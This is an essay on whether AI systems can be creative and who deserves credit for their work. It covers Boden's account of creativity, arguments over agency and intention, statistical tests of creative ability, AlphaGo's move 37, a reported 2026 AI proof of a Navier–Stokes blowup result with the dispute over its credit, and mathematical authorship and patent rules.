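A system could report its internal states perfectly and never produce anything new, so an observer judging whether it creates has to look at what it makes and how it makes it. Most discussions start from the philosopher Margaret Boden. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), she defined it as an ability to produce things, whether ideas or physical objects, that are "new, surprising, and valuable".

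### New, surprising and valuable

Boden calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if nobody has had it before. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently. Newton's invention would have been creative even if Leibniz had finished first, because it was new to Newton. Similarly, a student who works out for herself that free will might be compatible with determinism has a psychologically creative idea, although philosophers have defended that view for millennia.

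The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner argues that a creator must not have copied the idea. This takes some work to establish for a language model, which is trained on so much text that an idea new to its users may already be in its training data. A judge can search that data for close matches. If the developers keep the data secret, the judge can set a task that nobody is likely to have written about, such as a limerick about a dentist, a tuba and last Tuesday's weather.

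The answer also depends on whether the judge is assessing a single conversation or the model behind it. If a chatbot tells the same joke to a thousand people, the joke is new in each conversation, but the model has produced only one joke.

Philosophers disagree about whether a creative thing must be valuable, because people can be creative in doing harm. Berys Gaut says that it need only be good of its kind, so a new instrument of torture qualifies if it works well. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird think that even one that fails could be creative. Gaut's version is easier to apply to machines, since engineers can test whether a new design would work well as a bridge without deciding whether anybody should build it.

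Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity by how each produces a surprising idea. Combinational creativity combines familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Niels Bohr did when he compared the atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new that the rules of a domain already allow. English grammar lets a writer put any number of adjectives before a noun, and Dickens used this freedom to call Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner". Transformational creativity changes the rules themselves, as Schoenberg did when he dropped the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key.

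Boden calls the elements and rules of a domain its conceptual space. Whether someone is exploring a space or transforming it depends on how we define the space. Schoenberg left the space of music with a home key, but he was still exploring the larger space of everything an orchestra can play. Anyone who claims that machines can't transform a conceptual space therefore needs to say which rules they mean.

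### The spilled paint

Gaut imagines that you accidentally knock over some paints in a studio, and they spill onto a canvas and make a beautiful picture. The picture is new, surprising and valuable, but you have not been creative, because the picture came about by pure luck. Yet it meets psychologists' usual definition of creativity, which requires only novelty and value.

The psychologist Teresa Amabile accepts this consequence, arguing that judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from. Judging blind is a sensible precaution, because it stops people from marking a poem down because a machine wrote it. But it only measures how good the poem is, and to credit anyone with the poem, we also have to know whether it was a fluke.

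### The case for conscious intentions

Many philosophers think that the person in the studio wasn't creative, because she didn't intend to make a picture. In their view, only a being that acts on conscious intentions can be creative. In *Creativity Reconsidered*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) call this the intentional agency condition. They argue against it but also collect the reasons given for it.

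One reason is that accidents like the spilled paint don't count. Another, which Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes give in *Attributing Creativity*, is that "creative" is a term of praise, and people deserve praise only for things they are responsible for. Paul and Stokes also appeal to ordinary language. If someone watching a sunset said "This sunset is creative", we would think they were talking nonsense. A believer who sees the sunset as God's work could sensibly call it creative, because the believer thinks an agent made it.

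Their other argument is about how people defend such judgements. Suppose Maggie says that a Jackson Pollock painting is creative, and Phil asks why. She will probably describe how Pollock worked, dripping and throwing paint onto a canvas on the floor, as well as how the painting looks. Paul and Stokes concede that none of their arguments is conclusive by itself, but think that together they make a strong case that creativity requires the right kind of process.

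Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, argue that AI pictures, however beautiful, are really creative only if they express agency. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, adds that creativity requires curiosity, a motivation to pursue goods such as knowledge, and concludes that current AI has neither agency nor curiosity.

These arguments support requiring a certain kind of process better than they support requiring conscious intention. The spilled paint example shows that luck isn't enough, but requiring a dependable skill would also rule out luck. People praise a child's singing voice without holding the child responsible for it, and they rarely mean "creative accounting" as praise. Maggie might also mention that Pollock said he painted in a kind of trance. That describes his process, but it hardly supports the view that he was carrying out conscious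 intentions.

Paul McCready may be a counterexample to Brainard's condition, since he said he took up human-powered flight because he needed the prize money to pay off his debts. Brainard could reply that McCready must have become curious about the problem once he started. But then curiosity may only be what usually keeps people working on a hard problem, and a machine might keep working on it for some other reason.

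### Skill in place of understanding

Gaut thinks creativity requires agency, and he calls what an uncreative process lacks "flair". Helliwell, in *Can AI Create with flair?*, summarises flair as a relevant purpose, some understanding or skill, judgement in applying any rules, and an ability to evaluate the work in hand. Gaut motivates each part with a different case. The spilled paint had no purpose behind it. Charles Goodyear, who discovered how to vulcanise rubber, showed no skill in Gaut's view, because he just mixed raw rubber with one material after another. Someone who paints by numbers exercises no judgement. A chimpanzee may not be evaluating its work, since its painting may look good only because a trainer took it away before the animal covered it with more paint.

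Gaut doubted that computers could have flair because John Searle had argued that they manipulate symbols without understanding them. Helliwell points out that Gaut sometimes words the requirement as understanding or skill, and argues that skill is enough. Gaut describes a skill as a learned accomplishment that can improve with practice and that not everyone has. A trained image generator fits this description fairly well. Skill also doesn't seem to require the understanding needed to explain what one does, since great athletes can be poor coaches.

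Helliwell's main example of evaluation is less convincing. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network makes pictures while a second learns to distinguish them from the real pictures in a training set, and the first improves by making pictures that the second mistakes for real ones. But the second network rates how closely a picture resembles existing ones, and resemblance is a poor measure of value and almost the opposite of novelty. The second network is also normally used only during training, so the first works alone when a user later asks for a picture. An agent that writes a program, tests it and rewrites the parts that fail is a better example.

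In another article, *Creativity, Agency, and AI* (2025), Helliwell argues that the reasons for requiring agency don't justify requiring intentional action, and that a minimal kind of agency, being directed at a goal, is enough. This standard excludes the spilled paint but not a thermostat, so having a goal can be only part of what makes a system creative.

### Tuning and ability

In *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence*, Langland-Hassan argues that a work can be neither intended nor accidental. If you strum a guitar tuned to an open chord, it is no accident that the notes harmonise. Training tunes a neural network in a similar way, and experience has tuned the songwriter Neil Young. Langland-Hassan quotes Young as saying that when he notices himself thinking about a song, he stops and waits for another idea. Paul Simon says he consciously tries not to think about what a song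 should say.

Such cases refute the idea that a creator must have the finished work in mind beforehand. Kronfeldner likewise says that anyone who could completely foresee the result would not need a creative process. But Young did sit down to write a song, and he decided when to stop. Everything he says is compatible with the view that creating requires only an intention to make something of a certain kind. The songwriters' reports are also weak evidence of what happened in their minds, since the theory that songs arrive from nowhere is very popular among musicians.

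Pearson and colleagues build on the idea of tuning but think it is incomplete, because a single good result could still be a fluke, and a machine that expressed its tuning in the same picture again and again would not be creative. They propose that creativity is an ability to produce new and valuable things repeatedly and in a goal-directed way, and that this ability depends on how a system is organised. On this view, intentions are evidence of the ability. If a woman announces that she will write a villanelle about her divorce and then writes a good one, we can be fairly sure that it wasn't luck. Other evidence could make us equally sure about a system that had no intentions.

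Pearson and colleagues consider Emily Brontë, who published only one novel. *Wuthering Heights* is still good evidence of her ability, because she planned it, dealt with obstacles and succeeded in countless smaller creative tasks in writing it. They also try to separate part of the argument from praise, suggesting that when we call a machine creative, we approve of its ability without implying that it deserves anything.

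This account matches virtue reliabilism, which also credits success to ability and, in Ernest Sosa's version, does not require intention. Someone who accepts that knowing requires no intention but insists that creating requires conscious intention needs to justify the difference. They could argue that the facts settle what a knower ought to believe, whereas a creator has to choose among many things worth making. But choosing well involves evaluating the options, and defenders of conscious intention have not shown that all evaluation must be conscious.

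A kaleidoscope is a harder case for Pearson and colleagues. Its mirrors guarantee that every turn gives a new and attractive pattern, so the results aren't luck. They could answer that the patterns soon look alike and that a kaleidoscope has no goal. But it may also seem to lack something more basic. It can't tell a beautiful pattern from a dull one, so it can't do anything to produce more of the beautiful ones.

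### Counting the phrase "creative AI"

Pearson and colleagues support their case with word counts from Google's collection of books, up to 2022, and a large collection of online newspapers and magazines from 2010 to 2022. They compared "creative AI" with "creative musician", "creative painter" and "creative engineer", and found that "creative AI" had become much more common, with a sharp rise in the books beginning around 2017. They take this as a sign that writers are increasingly comfortable calling AI creative. However, they concede that some of the sentences may deny that AI is creative or merely discuss the question, and they call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive.

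The growing use of phrases like "creative AI" is weaker evidence than claimed that people see AI as creative. When people write more about AI, almost every phrase containing "AI" becomes more common, so the useful figure would be the share of mentions of AI that call it creative. "Creative AI" can also mean AI for creative work, just as "creative software" usually means software for designers. The counts also stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, so they don't show how people describe current systems.

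A better study would collect sentences that sincerely call a particular system creative, leaving out denials and jokes. Researchers would then ask the writers whether they would still call the system creative if they were sure it had no conscious intentions. A survey by Caterina Moruzzi, which Pearson and colleagues cite, found that people rated artificial systems lower than humans for both agency and creativity, and that the two ratings tended to rise together. This could be because people think creativity requires agency, or because they treat agency as evidence of creativity.

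Both sides rely on weak evidence about usage, since the remark about the creative sunset also depends on how people talk. Better support for Pearson and colleagues comes from philosophers who call AI creative while explicitly denying that it has conscious intentions. Even if these philosophers are wrong, they don't seem to be contradicting themselves.

### What agents make and what they are

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) explain part of the disagreement by separating what agents produce from what they are. A system has functionalist creativity if its products are new, surprising and valuable. Ontological creativity also concerns the process, the creator and the creator's surroundings. Franceschelli and Musolesi conclude that agents built on language models already have functionalist creativity of the combinational and exploratory kinds but lack important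 parts of ontological creativity.

They also distinguish an agent's product from the steps it took. An agent may reach a creative product by ordinary steps, or take a creative step that makes no difference to the product, like a chef who invents a new way to cut carrots for an unremarkable stew.

Unlike a bare language model, an agent can produce a result, evaluate it and try again, which is close to the process that Amabile described in people. Franceschelli and Musolesi see three remaining gaps: agents have no interest in a task for its own sake, their experiences make no lasting change to the underlying model, and they have no intentions or personality.

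The evidence on motivation doesn't show that interest is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a classic experiment in which children made less creative drawings when researchers offered them a prize, and another in which students wrote more creative short-story titles when they could earn money. Lasting memory doesn't seem necessary either. A composer who couldn't form new memories might finish a good sonata by rereading the score as she went. But she would find it hard to develop a style over the years, and so would an agent that kept no notes.

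Franceschelli and Musolesi also argue that agents can't reach transformational creativity. An agent chooses its actions, and even writes its own tools, using a model of the probabilities of human language, so they think it must stay within what people have already conceived. They mention that GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics, but regard this as extending a pattern.

This argument commits the redescription fallacy by inferring a limit on what a system can do from how it was trained. When a program checks the answers during training, it can reward a solution that no human text contains. The argument dates from April 2026, before OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and nobody could have predicted from the training method alone whether the agents would succeed. Franceschelli and Musolesi also admit that nobody knows how to test properly for transformational creativity,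 which is a good reason to suspend judgement about whether agents have it.

### Evidence of a creative ability

Repeated success is the best evidence that a system creates, provided that the successes differ from one another. Langland-Hassan describes a study in which Erik Guzik and colleagues gave GPT-4 and 24 students part of the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking. The tasks included suggesting unusual uses for an object and guessing the consequences of an imaginary event. GPT-4's best session out of eight matched or beat the best student on the number, variety and originality of ideas. But if the sessions and the students had been equally good, GPT-4 would still have had the top score on any one measure a quarter of the time, because it had eight of the 32 scores. Comparing typical scores tells us more about an ability than comparing the best ones. Langland-Hassan adds that most of the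 differences were significantly in GPT-4's favour.

Variation is a sign of ability when the system controls it. A music box that repeats one tune isn't composing, and neither is a cat that walks across a piano and plays different notes each time. A language model's answers vary because it picks each token partly at random from the more likely ones. A judge could test for control by giving a system the same task fifty times, counting the different ideas it produces, and checking whether the unusual ones are as good as the obvious ones.

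A stated aim is good evidence if it is specific and difficult. Someone who promises a story in which every sentence is a question, and then writes a good one, probably didn't do it by luck. Agents often write plans before they start, but a plan might have no effect on what follows. A tester can check by altering the plan and seeing whether the product changes with it.

Explanations given afterwards need more caution. When Langland-Hassan asked GPT-4 to explain a poem it had written, it said that it had chosen to rhyme alternate lines, but it had competently written couplets. The explanation therefore told him little about how GPT-4 wrote the poem. A better method is to question the system about possible changes to a line, as Turing's imaginary examiner did. A system that knows why a line works should be able to say which changes would spoil it.

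Obstacles show whether a system can find another way to its goal. Pearson and colleagues point out that if you interrupt a language model and tell it that its story isn't creative, it can change its approach, but it might only be obeying. The judge should ask readers which version is better without telling them which is new, and should try giving the system bad advice, which a capable writer ought to resist.

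Pearson and colleagues add that knowing a system was built to produce new and valuable things is some reason to expect it can do so again. This is fair if the machine has already succeeded once or twice, but a company's hopes for its product can't replace those results.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's AI company DeepMind, played a series of games against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Its 37th move in the second game astonished experts. Helliwell quotes Lee as saying that he had thought AlphaGo merely calculated probabilities, but that the move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

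AlphaGo has two neural networks and a search procedure. DeepMind trained it on 28.4 million moves from 160,000 games between human players, then had it play about 100 million games against earlier versions of itself. The policy network suggests promising moves, and the value network estimates how likely a position is to lead to a win. The search follows some of the suggestions several moves ahead, plays the game out from there in simulation, and uses the results to revise its estimate of each possible next move. It also tries some moves the policy network doesn't recommend. The philosopher Marta Halina argues that this exploration lets AlphaGo go beyond its training.

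Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched mechanically through possible positions, which Gaut once called the epitome of an uncreative way to play. AlphaGo also searches, but Go allows far too many games for any computer to examine them all, so AlphaGo has to select the most promising ones to examine. Helliwell doubts that we can dismiss it as a mechanical searcher, though she also doubts that the case for creative machines should rest on move 37.

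The version of AlphaGo that played Lee first learned from human games. It had learned the human tradition thoroughly and still departed from it, which makes the move more impressive. People sometimes mistakenly explain the move by saying that AlphaGo had never absorbed human habits. Langland-Hassan quotes the music producer Rick Rubin, who wrote that the program learned Go from scratch, with no lessons from experts.

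The move was new and surprising to experts. Its value is harder to establish from the game's result, because a strong player can win despite a poor move. A proper test would require many games from the same position, some with the move and some with alternatives. By Boden's classification, the move was exploratory, since the rules of Go allowed it, but it was closer to transformational if the conceptual space is what professionals regarded as good play. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later found that human players' moves became better and more varied after Go programs arrived, but this was an effect of such programs generally, not of one move.

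The other evidence is mixed. AlphaGo varied its play in a controlled way, because its search tested each unusual move before the program chose it. It responded to obstacles by searching again after every move Lee made. It never stated an aim, but its designers had built it to win, and it pursued winning consistently. That aim did not include originality. AlphaGo couldn't explain move 37 in words, but engineers could examine the lines of play it had searched, and that kind of record is better evidence than a fluent explanation invented afterwards.

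AlphaGo's victories show that it is very good at winning at Go, but not that it repeatedly finds good and surprising moves, which a creative ability requires. People remember move 37 because it stood out from hundreds of others. A fair assessment would count every move that experts thought strange at the time and work out what share turned out to be strong. If that share was high, AlphaGo had a creative ability in Go on Pearson and colleagues' account. Someone who thinks creativity requires conscious intentions would still deny this, however high the share.

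### Twelve successes in 400 tries

Suppose a program designs paper aeroplanes. A design succeeds if it flies more than 20 metres and doesn't match anything in a large catalogue of known designs. Random folding succeeds once in 1,000 tries. The program makes 400 designs, and 12 succeed.

By luck alone, we would expect 400 × 0.001 = 0.4 successes. The chance of 12 or more is

P(X ≥ 12) = Σₖ₌₁₂⁴⁰⁰ C(400, *k*) × 0.001ᵏ × 0.999⁴⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁴

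where C(400, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* designs from 400. That is about one chance in 50 trillion, so random folding is not a believable explanation.

If the company had secretly made 10,000 designs and published only the best 400, luck alone would give about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 successes, and 12 or more about 30 per cent of the time. The same 12 aeroplanes would then be almost no evidence of ability. Anyone who judges AI by the poems and pictures people share online has the same problem, because hardly anyone shares the failures.

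The calculation also assumes that the designs are independent. If all 12 were small variations on one good idea, the program may have been lucky only once, and the chance of at least one success in 400 random tries is about 33 per cent.

Random folding is also a weak baseline. Suppose a simple program that swaps the wings and noses of aeroplanes in the catalogue succeeds once in 50 tries. It would average eight successes in 400 tries, and would reach 12 or more about 11 per cent of the time. The 12 successes would then be poor evidence that the program being tested can do more than recombine old parts. Recombining old parts can be creative in Boden's combinational sense, but only if the program does it better than blind swapping.

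A tester should therefore fix the number of tries in advance, keep every result, count close variations as one success and compare the program with a simple rival. Even if this rules out luck, an engineer could have secretly put 12 good designs into the program. To rule that out too, the tester can change the task, for example by asking for aeroplanes made of heavy card. Designs stored for thin paper would probably fly badly, while a program that can design aeroplanes should adapt. How much of the remaining credit belongs to the programmers or users is a separate question.

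### Judging and revising one's own work

The program's other 388 aeroplanes failed. If it can't tell them from the good ones, somebody has to throw all 400 to find out which to keep. In that case the program has a modest ability to generate designs, and whoever throws the aeroplanes supplies the judgement, as the trainer did for the chimpanzee.

Suppose instead that before any test flights the program picks 20 designs as its best, and 9 of them are among the 12 successes. Twenty designs picked at random would include fewer than one success on average. The program can evidently judge its own work, although it missed three of the good designs. Cognitive integration adds to a creative ability by letting the system use its knowledge of paper and air to make designs and its judgement to choose which ones to keep.

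A system's judgement of its designs has to be at least partly independent of whatever produced them. The same tendencies that lead a model to write clichés may lead it to rate them highly. For a program that designs aircraft, test flights are a better check because their results don't depend on the program's own ratings. Poems are harder to check because the closest equivalent to a test flight is having someone read them.

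To test whether the program can revise, the tester could let it improve 100 of its designs after seeing how far they flew, and have it make 100 completely new ones for comparison. If the revised designs fly no farther than the new ones, revision has added nothing. The tester could also give the program false distances for some designs. If false distances help as much as true ones, the program isn't learning from the flights and is only making more attempts.

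A system doesn't always need a separate step of judgement. An experienced potter can throw good bowls all day without pausing to assess each one, because years of practice have removed most of her bad habits. Training can do the same for an image generator, and Langland-Hassan's idea of tuning seems right to that extent. But the potter's habits are a poor guide when she tries a clay she has never used. The further a system departs from what it practised, the more it needs some way to tell a good departure from a mistake. Integration therefore matters most for transformational creativity. When Schoenberg gave up the home key, he lost many of the rules he could have used to judge whether a piece worked, and had to judge by listening.

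Human creators sometimes misjudge their own work. According to an old story, Virgil wanted his friends to burn the *Aeneid*. A machine should not fail the test for misjudging some of its poems if competent poets misjudge theirs about as often.

AlphaGo does well by this standard. Its policy network had learned from human play and probably would not have chosen move 37 by itself, but the search explored the move and the value network helped to assess what would follow from it. One part of the system corrected another, which changed what AlphaGo played. But this integration covers only the game of Go. AlphaGo couldn't notice that a game had become dull or propose a more interesting rule, as a human player might.

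## Dividing credit among the machine, its makers and its users

Although nobody at DeepMind chose AlphaGo's move 37, people there chose the game, collected the human matches it learned from and designed its search. Someone could therefore accept that the move was creative but credit the creativity to those people.

### Borrowed intentions

Pearson and colleagues discuss an argument, which they associate with Raphaël Millière, that any intention behind a machine's work comes from people. Programmers write the algorithms, other people select the training data, and users write the prompts. On this view, someone who calls an image generator creative is giving it credit that belongs to these people.

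Pearson and colleagues reply that none of these people can accurately foresee what the system will produce. Users usually write very little, and some image generators have a language model rewrite the prompt, which further reduces the user's influence. The results often surprise the programmers too. Pearson and colleagues allow that the case may be different when an artist builds a small model and also writes its prompts.

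But people don't normally lose credit for a result because they didn't foresee it. A wildlife photographer who leaves a motion-triggered camera in a forest can't foresee that a leopard will walk past, yet she still gets credit for the picture, because her choice of place, angle and light explains much of what is good about it. Pearson and colleagues also can't easily appeal to foresight, since they deny that a creator has to intend the result. If a machine can be creative without intending the picture it makes, its programmers can be creative without intending that picture too.

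Having the right intention isn't enough for credit either. If a violin teacher hopes for years that a pupil will write a great concerto, and the pupil does, the teacher deserves thanks, but the credit for composing it belongs to the pupil.

Another response is to spread the credit over everyone and everything involved. Pearson and colleagues object that this clashes with a growing intuition that the creativity lies in the AI system itself. But studies of reviewers and artists suggest that intuitions about credit are a poor guide. A better objection is that spreading the credit is uninformative, because every achievement has a network of helpers behind it and we want to know what each of them did.

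### Four questions to ask

Someone dividing the credit can ask who chose the problem, who supplied the decisive idea, who selected the result, and who could have corrected it if it was wrong. Suppose a woman opening a bookshop asks a chatbot for forty names. She rejects her favourite because another local business already uses it, and picks "Spine" instead. The chatbot supplied the name, but she set the task, made the choice and caught a mistake. If she had accepted the first name on the list, the chatbot would deserve more of the credit.

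Imagining each contributor replaced by another competent one also helps in dividing credit. If any customer could have typed the same request and got the same list, the customer who typed it deserves little credit for the list.

The answers don't usually add up to percentages. Suppose a proof needs a mathematician's strategy and a machine's calculation. Without either there is no proof, so each seems responsible for all of it. Economists have a standard way round this, the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined. When all *n* contributors are indispensable, each gets the same share:

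share = 1/*n*

Saying who did which part is more informative than dividing credit equally among all the indispensable contributors. An equal split would give the mathematician, the machine and the technician who switched it on a third each, which is absurd as a measure of ability because almost anyone could have pressed the switch.

Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, suggests subtracting from a paper everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The person gets credit for the rest, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a concept. This might help a hiring committee decide what a mathematician can add to the tools. But it is an odd account of credit, because someone who proved a theorem unaided could lose credit for it when a company released a better model. People can deserve credit for doing something that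 a machine could do more easily, as marathon runners do for covering a distance that a bus could drive.

### How OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For decades mathematicians had wanted to know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowup. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

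The company describes its method in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. They set groups of agents running on an unreleased model to work on all the open problems. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that blowup doesn't happen, and proving C or D would show that it can. The researchers gave the two kinds to separate groups.

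The researchers also tried the agents on easier problems. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to prove that blowup can occur without an outside force in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler result and encouraged different groups to try different approaches. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

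The successful group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to verify the proof and translate it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents had sent one another 2.7 million messages about the problem.

### The dispute with Tristan Buckmaster

Two other mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, were already close. They had been collaborating privately with the help of several companies' models, and they announced a proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force about 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

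Both teams relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa in Madrid, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The strategy combines an infinite series of layers, each a well-behaved solution, into one that blows up. The combined force had previously been too rough to meet the conditions of the prize, but both teams appear to have found a way to keep it smooth.

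Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports Buckmaster's side. He saw "a bright red flag" when he heard that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else working that way. He and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on them and got no answer. He also says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, twice pressed for Alpöge to be removed as an author and asked why Buckmaster would ruin his career by going public. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the drafts and is not accusing anyone, but he wants an independent investigation.

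OpenAI says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, but called this unlikely. According to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, a 2026 article in KDnuggets, the company also says that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model.

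Bubeck denies asking anyone to remove Alpöge from his own work, according to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Bubeck says they were discussing whether Buckmaster might lead a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, and that it seemed inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of the rewrite. He apologised for the remark about Buckmaster's career. When TNW published its report, neither account had been independently checked.

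The use of a force is weaker evidence of a leak than Buckmaster suggests. Versions C and D of the official problem already allow one, and OpenAI gave its agents those versions. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, which probably included the Madrid papers. But OpenAI gained something from the pair, because the rumour about their work prompted its effort and suggested that such problems were within reach. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that if a rumour can set off such a large AI effort, people may stop sharing promising ideas. The agents' logs and the model's training records would be better evidence than anyone's memory of the meetings.

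### Who deserves credit for the proof

The Clay Institute made the problem famous, and OpenAI's researchers decided to concentrate on it. The agents didn't choose the problem or decide when to drop the other problems.

The decisive idea had at least two parts. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa supplied the strategy, and the agents seem to have found the remaining step. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Bubeck says OpenAI's team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not meaningfully contribute to the mathematics.

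He had also told Alpöge that the proof needed "very little human input", which Buckmaster says was untrue. OpenAI's own account supports Buckmaster, since it describes people dividing up the versions, moving agents between problems and having ideas passed between groups. This doesn't mean people did the mathematics. The head of a hospital can decide which research teams get money without being able to do their experiments.

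The checks in Lean did most of the selection and correction, because a faulty step would have failed them. But people had to confirm that the statement being checked was the one the Clay Institute meant, since that can't be checked in Lean. Only people could withdraw the announcement if they found a discrepancy.

On this evidence, the agents as a group deserve most of the credit for the last mathematical step, the Madrid pair for the strategy, and OpenAI's researchers for organising the search. No single agent deserves much credit for the proof. If an investigation found that Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts had shaped the model, they would deserve part of the credit for the last step.

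Bubeck's first message to Alpöge offered the two of them "all the academic accolades" for OpenAI's result. OpenAI could give them honours or a place on a paper, but that would not make them responsible for a proof they had not seen.

### Expertise and understanding

People may lose something when they no longer use their own expertise to find a solution, even if the machine that finds it deserves credit. *AI and the Decentering of Disciplinary Creativity* (Duede, 2025) defines disciplinary creativity as the creative use of a field's expertise to solve a problem that its experts value. A computer can extend this creativity or displace it.

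Duede's example of extension is the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken showed that every map must contain at least one arrangement from a finite list. A computer then checked that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest map needing five colours. The computer did an enormous amount of checking, but it followed the two mathematicians' plan.

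His example of displacement is a 2023 result about cap sets, which resemble a puzzle from the card game Set. In the eight-feature version, each feature of a card has three possible values, so the deck has 3⁸ = 6,561 cards. Three cards match if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The problem is to lay out as many cards as possible with no matching three. Before the 2023 result, the record was 496 cards.

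The researchers asked a language model trained on computer code to write a short function that scored how desirable each card was to include. A fixed program used the scores to build a layout, and another program checked and measured it. The system returned the most successful functions to the model as examples to improve on. After about a million rounds, it had a layout of 512 cards. Duede argues that this approach may well be creative, but that it bypassed mathematical expertise, because only the checking program contained any mathematics specific to the problem.

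That understates what the people contributed. Somebody had to see that a scoring function was worth searching for and write the program that turned scores into layouts. One of the researchers, Jordan Ellenberg, had earlier helped prove an important limit on the size of cap sets. Still, the same framework worked on quite different problems, so Duede is right that the method drew much less on the problem's own branch of mathematics than Appel and Haken's did.

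The Navier–Stokes proof fits neither example well. The approach drew on specialised work about fluids, but OpenAI's researchers didn't have that expertise. The field's knowledge was still essential, and the agents applied it.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but said solutions are only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as benchmarks. In the past, anyone who solved such a problem usually had to understand something new and could explain it to others. Now a proof can be correct without anyone having gained that understanding. Quanta Magazine quotes Buckmaster calling one of his own papers with Alpöge "AI slop", although Lean had verified its result.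 Whoever turns such a proof into an explanation that mathematicians can use deserves separate credit for doing so.

### Who signs the paper

By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's article *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* It reports that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, while the Leiden Declaration, signed by thousands of mathematicians, reserves credit for humans.

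People were already discussing OpenAI's practice in the spring. Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) describes a paper, on a geometry problem of Paul Erdős, that lists only "OpenAI" as its author. When the blog named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Bubeck objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that nobody should single out the people at the end of the process. Crediting the company is fair to the engineers who built the model, but readers can't learn from its name who steered the work or how much steering it needed.

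Readers can tell from Anthropic's practice that much of the mathematics came from a machine, but it is less clear which machine. "Claude" could refer to a set of weights, a single thread or a team of agents, and anyone checking whether the author could repeat the success needs to know which of these to test.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, advises mathematicians to disclose their use of AI, take personal responsibility for their results and not list AI systems as authors, TNW reports. Most publishers follow a similar rule from the Committee on Publication Ethics, on the ground that a machine can't take responsibility for a paper. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, extends this to systems that can do research independently, arguing that scientists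 who use them should supervise them, report accurately what they did and answer questions about the work.

These are good reasons to have a human name on a paper, but they don't show that the machine had none of the ideas. Journals publish papers by people who have died, and a dead mathematician can't answer questions or correct mistakes. Pennock could reply that the mathematician was responsible for her work while she was doing it. That explains why we might have blamed her for fraud, but we credit her with the theorem because she proved it.

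Some mathematicians declined to sign the Declaration because they thought a system that produces a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* defends the Declaration's insistence on human authors as a political statement rather than as something that follows from the concept of an author. This seems the right defense, because a profession can decide whom to hold responsible and whose careers to support without claiming that machines contribute nothing.

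Bylines cause trouble because they are supposed to show both who had the ideas and who takes responsibility for them. A short note with each paper could separate the two. Guo recommends saying what the tools did, such as searching the literature, looking for counterexamples or repairing a proof. It would also help to say who chose the problem and who checked that the final statement was the intended one.

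### Patents and copyright

Courts have had to decide similar questions because Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, applied for patents in many countries on a food container and a flashing light. He named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that an inventor must be a human being, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case the next year. An Australian judge sided with Thaler in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision in 2022. The UK Supreme Court ruled against him in 2023. South Africa granted him a patent in 2021, but its patent office does not examine whether an application merits one. In 2024, Germany's highest civil court required a human inventor but let Thaler add that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention.

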